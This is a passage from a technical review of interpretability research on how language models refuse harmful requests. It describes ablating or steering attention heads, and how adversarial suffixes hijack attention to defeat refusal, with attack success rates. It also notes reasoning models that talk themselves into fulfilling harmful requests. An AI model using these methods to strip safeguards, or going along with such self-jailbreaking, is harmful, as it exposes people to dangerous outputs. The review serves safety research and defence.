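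Compensation can also come from the next layer. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers in Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and two other model families partly reverse each other's contributions. When they removed one layer's output, the next layer's contribution could flip to point the same way as the missing one, and this effect was strongest in early layers. They caution that removing a whole layer's output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

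### Does refusal repair itself?

None of these measurements involved refusal. The papers that connect refusal with self-repair offer self-repair as an explanation without testing it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* cites it as a limit on what ablation alone can achieve in reasoning models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) suggests it as one possible reason why newer models might keep more of their refusals after someone deletes the refusal direction. It also cites a training method that taught models to rebuild refusal after such a deletion, which shows that a network can learn to repair refusal but not that ordinary chat models do so.

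Son and colleagues' results suggest that later components restore the refusal signal only partly, if at all. Ablating their five shared heads weakened the signal more than ablating random heads did, although the models might still have refused.

Researchers could test Srivastava and Panda's explanation with the same kind of measurement. They would record how much the 20 heads write along the refusal direction, zero those heads, and measure how far the total along that direction falls in later layers. If the heads had written 0.6 and the total fell by only 0.1, later components would have made up the other 0.5. If the heads had written almost nothing along the direction, later components would have had little to replace.

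### Why zeroing worked in one experiment and failed in another

The experiments differ in nearly every respect that could matter.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Srivastava and Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads chosen by | Change in the model when each head is ablated | Amount written along the refusal direction | Attention to the system prompt |
| Ablation | Uniform attention or zeroing | Zeroing | Zeroing |
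| Most heads ablated | 5 | About 200 | 20 |
| Prompt in the main test | No chat template or system prompt | No system prompt | System prompt with safety instructions |
| Judge | Keyword list with filters | Llama Guard 3 | Keyword list |

The best-supported of these differences is the choice of heads. When Zhou and colleagues zeroed groups of heads in Llama-2, the model still refused without some groups but not without others. Ju and Shimada also found that the choice mattered when they masked 25 heads in a smaller Llama model.

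*ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) used causal tracing to find heads that help reworded harmful requests succeed. Zeroing those heads lowered attack success by 4 to 13 percentage points in four models, while zeroing random heads lowered it by only 1 or 2. The models refused more, not less, but the result shows that zeroing about ten relevant heads can change the behaviour of Gemma-2-9B and similar models.

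Attention can be a useful guide to which heads to ablate if the choice also takes the harmful request into account. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that ablating heads whose attention to the request had fallen weakened the internal refusal signal more than ablating random heads did. Srivastava and Panda might have broken refusal with a better choice of heads, but nobody has compared the rankings in their models under their conditions.

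The difference between zeroing and uniform attention, which was large in Llama-2 but inconsistent in Vicuna, can explain at most part of the conflict. Huang and colleagues weakened refusal by zeroing, so zeroing alone can't account for Srivastava and Panda's null result. They left other ablation methods to future work, but uniform attention might not have changed Srivastava and Panda's result much. If a system prompt fills 60% of the text, a head with uniform attention still gives it 60% of its attention, although the weights on individual words change.

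System prompts matter in some models. When Arditi and colleagues deleted the refusal direction, a system prompt preserved most of Llama-2's refusals but made little difference in Qwen. The chat template may matter too. Zhou and colleagues' uniform-attention effect was about half as large with the official template and a short system prompt, but they added both at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The system prompt's role in the null result for Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B is untested. One more run with the same heads zeroed and no system prompt would settle it.

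The judge is the least likely explanation. If refusal had collapsed, the keyword list would have recorded a single flip only if nearly every harmful answer contained a listed phrase. The same list classed 11 of the intact Mistral's 50 replies as answers, so it can detect compliance. Srivastava and Panda say that their list cannot inflate attack success, which is too strong because garbled replies can count as answers. Such replies would have added flips here, though, so the low count supports their conclusion even more strongly. Nobody seems to have scored the same ablated replies with both kinds of judge.

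The number of heads may also explain some of the disagreement. Twenty heads are 2% of the total in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and 3% in Gemma-2-9B. In Ju and Shimada's model, masking 3.7% of the heads had a clear effect, but masking 1.5% did not. Huang and colleagues' example from Llama-3-8B required no more than 50 heads, or 4.9%, and they give no refusal rate for 20. Refusal in Llama-3-8B may therefore survive the loss of 20 heads under any of these rankings and fail somewhere between 20 and 50, in which case the two experiments on this model don't conflict.

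### Early heads, late heads

The rankings also differ in where they place the important heads. Zhou and colleagues' are in early layers, and Huang and colleagues' are in later ones. The location of Srivastava and Panda's top 20 varies by model. In Llama-3-8B, which Huang and colleagues also tested, nearly half are in the first layer. In Mistral-7B, they are spread over 12 of the 32 layers, and two early layers hold 34% of their total score. In Gemma-2-9B, they are spread over 14 of the 42 layers, with at most three in any one layer and none in the last 12.

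*The Hydra Effect* gives evidence that much of this disagreement could come from the scores themselves. It compares two ways of ranking layers on the same factual prompts. Ablating early layers had large effects on the answer, although those layers contributed almost nothing to it directly. Very late layers mattered almost entirely through their direct contribution, since few layers come after them. A ranking based on ablation, such as Zhou and colleagues', should therefore tend to favour early heads, whose output later layers build on, while a ranking based on what heads write, such as Huang and colleagues', should favour later ones. This inference comes from factual recall and has not been tested directly on refusal.

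Model differences could matter as well, and the best way to check is to run the same search on several models. Park and colleagues did part of this by running Zhou and colleagues' dataset-level search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They found heads in both early and late layers and describe the pattern as dispersed, more like a property of the whole model than of one location.

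The result is weaker evidence of dispersion than it seems. Park and colleagues marked every head with a score above zero. The score is a sum of angles, which can't be negative, so even a slight change in the model's activations is enough to mark a head. A few heads could still have accounted for most of the total. Causal tracing in the same paper found many of the marked heads active in both successful and failed jailbreaks, but Park and colleagues did not quantify the overlap. Nor do they report ablating the marked heads and measuring attack success. They reproduced Zhou and colleagues' search on a newer model, but did not reproduce the loss of refusal from ablating one head. They applied the search to only one model because the published code supports only Llama-style attention.

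The head-by-head evidence on refusal comes mostly from models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Kwon checked a 14-billion-parameter model, but only layer by layer, and tested nothing at 70 billion or above. Srivastava and Panda expect that larger models may spread refusal over more heads. Park and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks. Ablating a head could also change which networks process the token, so a change in refusal could come from either the loss of the head or the change in routing.

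## The heads that successful jailbreaks suppress

The ablation experiments disable heads by altering the model. A jailbreak changes only the prompt, but it also stops the model from refusing, so it may work by weakening the same heads. Three groups of researchers have found heads that contribute less to refusal when the prompt contains a jailbreak. Yin and colleagues went furthest, identifying heads that successful jailbreaks suppress in Llama-3-8B and pushing the output of eight of them away from refusal. The model had refused nearly all plain harmful requests before this change, and it answered 95% of them afterward.

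Weakening these heads enough is therefore one way to stop the model from refusing. There is less evidence on whether jailbreaks succeed because they weaken these heads.

### Attention drawn away from the request

Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and ran each one with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the adversarial suffix reduced the signal along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless instructions, while the signal stayed high with the random suffix.

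They then examined the eight heads that wrote most along the refusal direction. The adversarial suffix made these heads write much less along it, and their attention moved from the instruction to the suffix. A head's attention weights add up to one, so attention to the suffix leaves less for other text. Suppose a head writes 1 along the refusal direction for the request and 0 for other text, with each value multiplied by the attention that text receives. If the request receives 0.8 of the attention, the head contributes 0.8. If 0.6 then moves to the suffix, leaving 0.2 on the request, the head contributes only 0.2. Its parameters haven't changed, and it would still respond to the harmful words if it attended to them.

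The random suffix is a useful control because any added text could draw some attention away from the request. But the analysis covers only one suffix and one small model, and it is correlational. Arditi and colleagues did not restore the heads' attention to the request to test whether the model would refuse again.

Huang and colleagues made a broader comparison in their four models, using optimised suffixes, prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm, and adaptive attacks that use the model's output probabilities to search for effective wording. For each prompt, they added up the scores of the eight heads that wrote most along the refusal direction. The sum was lower for jailbreaks than for plain harmful requests. Different attacks weakened different heads. In Llama-2, the adaptive attacks almost eliminated the contribution of one important head while raising the score of another.

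Because the score is unsigned, the second head may have written more strongly towards refusal or against it. Huang and colleagues also don't report a control like the random suffix, so some of the drop could come from the extra text alone.

### Tracing refusal back to early heads

Scoring heads by what they write along the refusal direction misses any head whose output becomes a refusal signal only after later heads process it. Yin and colleagues tried to include such heads by working backwards from the refusal direction. They computed the direction with Arditi and colleagues' method, which selected a layer just before the midpoint of each model, and asked what earlier layers would have to write to produce it.

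If a component multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, then

$$(Wx)\cdot r = x \cdot (W^{T} r)$$

so $W^{T}r$ is the direction in the input that becomes $r$ in the output. For example, let $r$ be (1, 0), and let a head take the second entry of its input, halve it and write the result in the first entry. Then $W^{T}r$ is (0, 0.5). An earlier head that writes (0, 4) adds nothing along $r$ itself, but the later head turns its output into a contribution of 2.

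An attention head has two such matrices, the value matrix and the output matrix, so the tracing takes two steps:

$$r_v = W_O^{T}\, r^{(l)}, \qquad r_{\text{in}} = W_V^{T}\, r_v$$

The vector $r_v$ is the refusal direction in the head's own value space, and $r_{\text{in}}$ is the corresponding direction in the residual stream that the head reads. Adding $r_{\text{in}}$ over all the heads in a layer gives the direction for the layer below, and the procedure repeats down to the first layer. A head's activation score on a prompt is then

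$$s = z \cdot r_v, \qquad z = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} W_V x_j$$

where $i$ is the position at the end of the request. The score keeps its sign, unlike the one that Huang and colleagues used.

The tracing omits the feed-forward networks and the rescaling steps, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. It also uses only the value and output matrices, so it does not account for how strongly later heads attend to what an earlier head wrote. As printed, it omits the direct path too. A head's output stays in the residual stream, so a full linear trace would set the direction for the layer below to $r^{(l)} + \sum r_{\text{in}}$, but the published procedure keeps only the sum. It therefore follows signals that pass through a head in every layer along the way and misses those that an early head writes once and later layers leave unchanged. For the earliest layers, the traced direction is at best a rough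 guide to what a head contributes.

Yin and colleagues compared these scores across three kinds of prompt: harmless instructions, harmful requests that the model refused, and jailbreak versions of the same requests that it answered. The attacks included optimised suffixes, genetically evolved prompts, prompts filled with many example exchanges, and prompts rewritten by another language model. Of about 10,000 attack prompts, only 378 gave a usable pair for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

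For each head, they estimated the distribution of its scores on each kind of prompt and measured the overlap between two distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$\text{overlap} = \int \min\big(p_1(s),\, p_2(s)\big)\, ds$$

Identical distributions have an overlap of 1, and distributions with no values in common have an overlap of 0. If a head's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 4 on plain requests and from 3 to 7 on jailbreaks, the overlap would be 0.25.

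Yin and colleagues first kept the heads whose scores on harmful and harmless prompts overlapped by less than 0.5. They then compared each head's scores on plain harmful requests with its scores on jailbreaks. They considered a head stable if these scores overlapped by more than 0.5. If the overlap was below 0.5, they called the head "adversarially compromised" when its average score fell under jailbreaks and "safety-aligned" when it rose.

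| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 378 | 176 | 40 |
| Heads examined | 480 | 416 | 1,728 |
| Steady under attack | 43 | 80 | 200 |
| Suppressed | 20 | 21 | 62 |
| Strengthened | 19 | 17 | 83 |

In the two smaller models, more than 60% of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers, while the strengthened heads were mostly in the middle layers. The 70-billion-parameter model showed a similar division, though Yin and colleagues treat that result as a preliminary check.

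Raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the number of suppressed heads from 7 to 45 in Llama-3-8B and from 8 to 40 in Llama-2, though Yin and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold throughout that range.

A bigger gap is that the analysis leaves out failed attacks. Most of the 10,000 prompts failed, and these would be a natural comparison group. If failed jailbreaks suppressed the same heads just as much, the suppression could not explain why other jailbreaks succeeded.

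### Pushing eight heads against refusal

To test whether the suppressed heads matter, Yin and colleagues gave the models plain harmful requests and intervened on those heads. They did not zero them, scale them or overwrite their output. At the end of the request, they subtracted a multiple of the traced refusal direction from what each head produced:

$$z' = z - \alpha\, r_v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s' = s - \alpha \lVert r_v \rVert^2$$

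The head still attended to the same tokens, and its score fell by a fixed amount regardless of its original contribution. The rest of its output stayed the same. If a head scored 0.8 and the push lowered the score by 1.2, it would end up at −0.4, whereas zeroing would leave it at 0. The intervention can therefore make a head contribute to compliance, much as uniform attention did in the four-token example.

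This push may be closer to a real attack than zeroing is, because jailbreaks drove some early heads in Llama-2 well below their usual level on harmless prompts. However, Yin and colleagues do not show that their push was the same size as the shift jailbreaks cause. They chose its strength because smaller values had little effect and larger ones destabilised the text.

The table shows attack success rates in per cent. The fourth column covers all the suppressed heads in the model, and the last covers the same number of random heads.

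| Model | Before intervention | Eight suppressed heads | All suppressed heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | about 0 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | about 0 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | about 6 | about 7 | about 98 | not reported |

The rate changed little when the first few heads were altered, then climbed steeply before levelling off as more were altered. In one printed example, Llama-3-8B still refused with four heads altered and complied with five. One would expect this pattern if many components add to a refusal signal and the model refuses as long as the total stays above some threshold.

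The comparison with random heads makes it unlikely that any disturbance would have had the same effect, although the Llama-2 result varied widely between draws (95% interval of ±11.6 points). Random heads are still an imperfect control. The strength of the push depends on the squared length of $r_v$, so a head whose traced vector is four times as long gets a push 16 times as strong, and Yin and colleagues do not report these lengths. The suppressed heads are also concentrated in the earliest layers, where a disturbance affects everything that follows. Pushing the same heads equally hard in random directions would show whether the refusal direction matters or whether these heads are sensitive to any push.

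The paper does not say how replies were judged in this test, which makes the rates harder to interpret. In one example, Llama-2 first declined and then wrote the requested email. A keyword list would count that reply as a refusal, but a classifier would probably count it as an answer. In another, Llama-3 stopped refusing but explained how to use a screening system, when the request had been about evading it. A keyword list would count that reply as a success, but a careful reader might not. The printed replies are mostly fluent and on topic, so the models had not broken down, but Yin and colleagues did not run standard ability tests with the heads altered.

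Eight heads were far too few in Llama-3-70B. On a set of 50 requests, the rate reached about 76% with 20 heads and 97% with 40. Srivastava and Panda had expected larger models to spread refusal over more heads, and the higher count fits that. The proportion of heads was the same in both models, though, since 40 of the larger model's 5,120 heads and 8 of the smaller one's 1,024 both come to 0.8%.

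Differences in method may explain why the result for Llama-3-8B seems to conflict with Srivastava and Panda's, in which zeroing 20 heads in the same model eliminated only one refusal. Srivastava and Panda chose heads by attention to the system prompt, and zeroing can remove a head's contribution but not reverse it. Zeroing the eight heads that Yin and colleagues altered would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of heads and how much from reversing their contributions.

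### The heads that stay active

Yin and colleagues (ICML 2026, oral presentation) also write in their plain-language summary that a model may still "know" internally that a request is unsafe while failing to refuse it. They base this on the refusal signal that remains in the middle layers during a successful attack, and they attribute part of that signal to the strengthened heads.

To test this, they applied the same kind of push to the strengthened heads while the model processed successful jailbreaks. They then measured the average activation size in heads from the middle layers onwards.

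| | Plain harmful request | Jailbreak | Jailbreak, strengthened heads pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.397 | 0.222 | 0.181 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0086 | 0.0062 | 0.0053 |

Suppressing the strengthened heads lowered the activations by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. The jailbreaks had already lowered them by 44% and 28%, so the signal Yin and colleagues call robust is only partly robust. They give no value for harmless prompts, so it's unclear how much of the remaining activity is related to harm. They also don't report running this test on random heads.

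The test also can't measure an effect on refusal, because the jailbreaks had already stopped the model from refusing. Intervening on the strengthened heads during plain harmful requests would show whether the model uses them to refuse.

Yin and colleagues next asked which words in the prompt were responsible for each head's score. A head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so they could divide the score among them. The contribution of token $k$ is

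$$c_k = a_k\, \frac{(W_V x_k)\cdot r_v - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $a_k$ is the attention the token receives, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for that head on harmless prompts. They added up the contributions from the original request and those from the jailbreak text around it.

The request contributed about the same to both types of head, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The jailbreak text's median contribution was about −1.5 for the suppressed heads and +1.5 for the strengthened ones. Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks suppress certain heads selectively without erasing the model's representation of harm.

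The negative figure has two possible explanations. The jailbreak text may write against refusal through these heads, or it may just take attention from the request, as the suffix did in Arditi and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a head's average on harmless prompts is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the jailbreak text takes half of its attention but writes nothing along $r_v$. Its contribution is

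$$0.5 \times \frac{0 - 0.6}{0.2} = -1.5$$

Completely neutral text would thus look strongly suppressive in any head with a positive average on harmless prompts.

The positive figure raises a doubt about the strengthened heads. If their extra activity comes from the jailbreak text and not from the harmful request, they may be responding to a strange or manipulative prompt more than to harm. Putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak text would help to tell these apart. (The detector that Yin and colleagues built from a wider set of heads bears on this more directly.)

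Other work gives mixed support for the idea that models still recognise harm. Zhao and colleagues found that when their models answered harmful prompts, the internal representations at the end of the request still resembled those of other harmful prompts. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that about 70% of harmful requests reworded to appear harmless succeeded. Its method separates a model's activations into many features, some of which track harm. The rewording also affected these harm features in a Gemma model, but less so in a Llama model. How well models still recognise harm may therefore depend on both the model and the attack.

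### Do real attacks depend on these heads?

Yin and colleagues state that suppressing these heads is sufficient for a jailbreak and that real attacks may use other routes. An example shows how both can be true. Suppose the heads contribute +0.6 towards refusal and the rest of the model contributes +0.4, and the model refuses when the total is positive. Lowering the heads to −0.6 makes the total −0.2, so the model complies. A real jailbreak might lower the heads only to +0.3 but lower the rest of the model to −0.7, which makes the total −0.4, and the model also complies. Restoring the heads to +0.6 would still leave the total at −0.1, so this jailbreak would have succeeded without suppressing the heads, even though suppressing them enough would have worked by itself.

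To test whether suppressing these heads is what makes a jailbreak succeed, researchers can restore the heads' outputs to their values for the plain request and see whether the model refuses. Yin and colleagues do not report this experiment. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran related tests on optimised suffixes in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, but they intervened on all the heads at once.

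The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and sampled 1,000 successful jailbreaks, using a fine-tuned classifier as the judge. When they blocked the chat-template tokens just before the reply from attending to the suffix in every layer, nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking later parts of the text from attending to the suffix had much less effect. When they forced the reply to begin with agreement, blocking the template tokens' attention to the suffix still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes, so the suffix does more than produce an agreeable opening.

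Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested the reverse, using 300 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair made the same harmful request, but one had a suffix that worked and the other had a suffix that failed. Copying the attention output at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one produced a jailbreak in most cases. For suffixes of this type, the attention output at those few tokens is thus necessary for nearly all successes and usually enough to cause one.

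To see what it delivers, they measured how much each stretch of text contributes to the attention output at the last token:

$$D_T = \frac{y_T \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

Here $y$ is the output of all the heads in a layer, and $y_T$ is the part from the tokens in $T$. The values for all the tokens add up to one. In the main example, the contribution of the harmful request began to fade in fairly early layers, and the suffix supplied nearly all of the output in later ones. This matches the shift that Arditi and colleagues saw in eight heads, and adds causal evidence that the route from the suffix matters.

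Unlike Yin and colleagues, they also looked at attacks that failed. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate the attention output more, with a correlation of 0.55 in one of the layers where the link was strongest. The trend held even among prompts that the model refused. Suffixes therefore dominate to varying degrees, and one can take over much of the attention output without stopping the refusal.

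The effect also appeared in other models. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the contributions passing from the user's text to the template tokens and scaled the 1% with the highest attention weights down to a tenth of their size. A set of attacks that had originally succeeded about 60% of the time then succeeded 9% of the time in Gemma 2, 16% in Qwen2.5 and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about two points.

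These results cover only optimised suffixes. Handwritten jailbreaks, which told the model to cooperate, dominated the attention output much less, so they probably rely more on another mechanism. Yin and colleagues used pairs that combined several types of attack, and averaging over them could hide such differences.

The studies also found the change in different layers. Yin and colleagues found suppressed heads mostly in the first layers of Llama-2 and Llama-3-8B. Huang and colleagues found weakened heads in the same two models, but they selected those heads with a ranking that favours middle and later layers. Both could be right if jailbreaks disturb early heads, leaving later heads with less information to turn into a refusal. One could test this by restoring only the early heads during a successful jailbreak and checking whether the later ones recover.

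## Reasoning models that refuse more when heads are ablated

Disabling heads can also make a model refuse more. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports this effect in reasoning models. Two of the models answered nearly a third of a set of plain harmful requests, and disabling about 3% of the heads brought harmful replies below 10%. Park and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect when they zeroed heads that help reworded requests succeed. In both cases, the researchers had chosen heads that work against refusal.

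### What a reasoning model does before it answers

An ordinary chat model begins its reply straight after the user's request, so its first token largely commits it to refusing or answering. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, a passage in which it works through the request. It then writes a marker that closes the reasoning, followed by the answer. It produces all of this one token at a time:

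$$P(t, y \mid x) = \prod_{k} P(t_k \mid x, t_{<k}) \cdot P(y \mid x, t)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $t$ is the reasoning and $y$ is the answer. The answer depends on everything in the reasoning, so a decision to refuse could form before the reasoning starts, during it, or at the marker that ends it.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) mainly studies R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made them by training versions of Llama and Qwen on about 800,000 samples from its much larger reasoning model, R1. The paper points out that DeepSeek trained R1 with a safety reward but documents no such training for the distilled models. That may be why they refuse unreliably. On JailbreakBench, the Llama-based model gave harmful answers to 32.0% of requests and the Qwen-based one to 31.2%.

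### The refusal cliff

To follow refusal through the reasoning, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. It takes the residual stream $h$ at one token in the last layer and computes

$$\text{refusal score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where training sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$. The examples of refusal were replies to AdvBench requests with a phrase like "I'm sorry" in their first 32 tokens. The other examples were harmless conversations from a public collection called UltraChat. The researchers trained the probe on 256 examples, always at the last token before the answer, and it classified more than 95% of the validation examples correctly.

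They then applied it to every token. In the poorly behaved models, the score on harmful requests rose during the reasoning, levelled off, and fell abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. They call this fall the refusal cliff, and it was larger in later layers. Before the cliff, the score was about as high as in better-behaved models of the same families. Phi and Qwen3 reasoning models, which did well on safety tests, had little or no cliff. Cutting the reasoning short by inserting the closing marker early made the cliff smaller and refusals more frequent.

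The researchers infer that these models recognise a harmful request and intend to refuse it, until something at the end suppresses the intention. The probe only partly supports the claim that they intend to refuse. Its refusal examples all came from harmful requests and its non-refusal examples all came from harmless ones, so, like Arditi and colleagues' direction, it might track harm instead of refusal. If so, a high score in mid-reasoning may only mean that the model is writing about something harmful. The probe also was not trained on tokens inside the reasoning, so the plateau is less trustworthy than the low score at the end.

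The keyword labels may also miss many refusals. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, labelled 50 replies from R1-Distill-Llama-8B by hand and found that a phrase list matched only 36% of the refusals. If that holds for the probe's training data, the probe was trained to recognise the minority of refusals with stock wording and might score the rest low. A better probe would be trained only on harmful requests, some that the model refused and some that it answered.

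### Tracing the drop to heads

The closing tokens are almost the same after every prompt, but the score fell only on harmful ones. The researchers therefore suspected that some heads were bringing in information from earlier text at that point. For each head $h$, they took its output $o_h$ at the drop, set the other heads in its layer to zero, and applied the probe without its final squashing step:

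$$s_h = w \cdot o_h + b$$

This score is signed, so it distinguishes heads that push towards refusal from heads that push away from it. Every score includes $b$, so a head that writes nothing scores $b$, and the dividing line is $b$ rather than zero. A small fraction of heads pushed strongly away from refusal, and the paper calls them refusal suppression heads. Like Huang and colleagues' score, this one measures only what a head writes directly.

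The researchers then scaled the suppression heads' output to zero and rescaled the result to keep its size stable, since the generated text might otherwise have broken down. If the rescaling covers a layer's whole attention output, it strengthens the remaining heads. For example, if zeroing one head shrinks that output from length 10 to length 8, restoring the length multiplies everything else by 1.25, including whatever favours refusal. Some of the increase in refusal could therefore come from the rescaling.

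The tests used plain requests from JailbreakBench and jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. Ablating 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%. Ablating 10% of them more than doubled the probe's refusal score.

The 3% makes much more sense as a share of all the heads in the model, although the abstract's phrase "of these heads" sounds like a share of the suppression heads. The researchers use 1%, 3% and 10% as thresholds for deciding which heads count as suppression heads, then zero those heads. They didn't generate replies at 10% because removing that many heads can make generation collapse, which removing a tenth of an already small group would hardly do. If this reading is right, 3% is about 31 of the 1,024 heads in the Llama-based model, or 24 of the 784 in the Qwen-based one, close to the numbers at which masking heads began to weaken refusal in chat models.

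The doubled score is therefore an internal measurement, from a setting in which the model might no longer have written coherent text. Even the result at 3% needs a control that the paper doesn't report, because garbled replies that a judge counts as harmless would make the ablation look more successful than it was. Such garbling probably explains why Ju and Shimada's model gave no harmful replies with 100 random heads masked. Zeroing 3% of heads at random in the R1 models, and checking that they still answer harmless questions, would rule out this explanation for the 3% result.

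The researchers warn that one activation can serve several tasks, so removing it may damage abilities unrelated to safety, and that self-repair may limit what ablation can achieve. They add that existing software can't easily run a model with some heads switched off. They present the ablation mainly as a check on their explanation and propose a different remedy.

### Heads for and against

If some heads promote refusal and others suppress it, the model's behaviour depends on their balance, and ablation can make refusal more or less likely. Suppose four heads contribute +0.9, +0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, and the model refuses when the total is positive. The total is −0.2, so it answers. Removing the −0.8 head raises the total to +0.6, so the model refuses, while removing the +0.9 head lowers it to −1.1. An unsigned score like that of Huang and colleagues can select both kinds of head, and the effects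 of ablating them together then partly cancel.

The starting refusal rate also matters. Srivastava and Panda's intact Llama-3 refused 49 of 50 harmful requests, so removing heads that oppose refusal could have added at most one refusal. The R1 models answered enough harmful requests for an increase to be visible. A chat model may have heads that suppress refusal but go unnoticed because it already refuses nearly every harmful request.

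A head can also suppress refusal indirectly, by making other tokens more likely. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* describes heads in Llama-3.1-8B that raise the probability of the correct letter on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Next-token probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of "B" leaves less for an apology. Ablating the top ten of these heads lowered the correct letter's probability from about 0.77 to 0.64 and raised a proxy for refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had almost no effect, a control that the cliff paper lacks. The shift was modest, since only about a third of the lost probability went to refusal, and the effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

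Reasoning models also have heads that seem to support refusal. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such heads in models whose reasoning can be switched off. With reasoning off, the prompt contains an empty reasoning section and the model answers at once. Some heads, mostly in the lower layers, attend strongly to the empty section as the model starts to reply to a harmful request. Intervening on these heads changed probe scores in a way that suggests they support refusal. This search scored heads by where they attend. The other search at the boundary between reasoning and answer scored them by what they write, and it found heads with the opposite effect.

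### Choosing training examples by the size of the drop

The remedy in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* is further fine-tuning on a small set of examples, which the researchers select with the probe. If $I$ is the refusal score on the plateau and $I'$ the score just before the answer, an example's misalignment score is

$$\text{MS} = I - I'$$

An example with a plateau of 0.9 and a final score of 0.2 has a misalignment score of 0.7. An example that stays at 0.9 scores zero, as does one that stays at 0.2, where the model apparently never detected the harm. The Cliff-as-a-Judge method keeps the examples with the largest drops. The researchers kept 700 of about 40,000 examples in the WildJailbreak training set, or 1.7%. The table compares the resulting attack success rates, in per cent, with those from other ways of choosing examples.

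| Examples chosen by | Number | JailbreakBench, Llama-based | JailbreakBench, Qwen-based | WildJailbreak, Llama-based | WildJailbreak, Qwen-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| Full set | about 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Llama Guard | 5,616 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Size of the drop | 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

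The 700 examples achieved most of the improvement, and scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by a point or less. On WildJailbreak, the Qwen-based model gave six times as many harmful answers as it did after full training, so the paper's description of the results as "comparable" is a little generous. More importantly, the paper doesn't compare these examples with 700 drawn at random. A few hundred examples of any kind might have done nearly as well, in which case we could learn little about the cliff from the result. The tests also don't measure refusals of harmless requests, a common side effect of safety training.

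### Where in the reasoning refusal fails

Studies from 2026 on the same R1 models differ on when the signal drops. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) place the drop at the start of the reasoning in *First Token Matters*. They compared three distilled models with ordinary chat models from the same families, measuring activations along refusal vectors derived from the chat models' safety heads. The two models in each pair had partly similar signals while processing a harmful request. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's signal dropped, and the gap between the two widened by 189% of the average signal in the Llama pair, 100% in the larger Qwen pair and 20% in the smaller one.

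Some of this gap is expected, because at that token the chat model is about to write an apology, while the reasoning model is usually about to write something like "Okay", even when it goes on to refuse. Forcing the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", gives stronger evidence. It cut harmful answers on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen-based 7B model.

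Yang, Yu and colleagues also trained the embedding of one special token to place at this position, using 1,000 examples. Harmful answers fell to 2.2% and 4.8%, so a small training set can greatly reduce them without selecting examples by cliff size. But on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, the error rate rose from 5.2% to 11.6% in the first model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the second.

The opening of the reasoning also mattered in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments. They took prompts that R1-Distill-Llama-8B sometimes refused and sometimes complied with, and had it continue the reasoning from different opening sentences. For a request about identity theft, the model always refused after an opening that described someone asking the question, and almost always complied after one in which it began working out how a person might do it. On prompts like this, a late drop in the refusal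 score may only reflect a choice the model made many sentences earlier. Forcing a cautious opening and seeing whether the drop disappears would test this.

Depending on its content, reasoning can make a model more or less likely to refuse. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models trained further on harmless mathematics or programming would invent innocent explanations for a harmful request and then fulfil it. Yang, Meier and colleagues found reasoning that protected refusal. They took 100 harmful requests that R1-Distill-Llama-8B had refused and shifted its activations away from refusal. The model then complied with 39% when its original reasoning was kept, 70% when the reasoning was deleted, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning under the shift. When they removed the shift but kept the new reasoning, it still complied with 48%. Cutting reasoning short increased refusals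 in the cliff experiments, but those models often complied to begin with, whereas here the original reasoning had led to a refusal every time.

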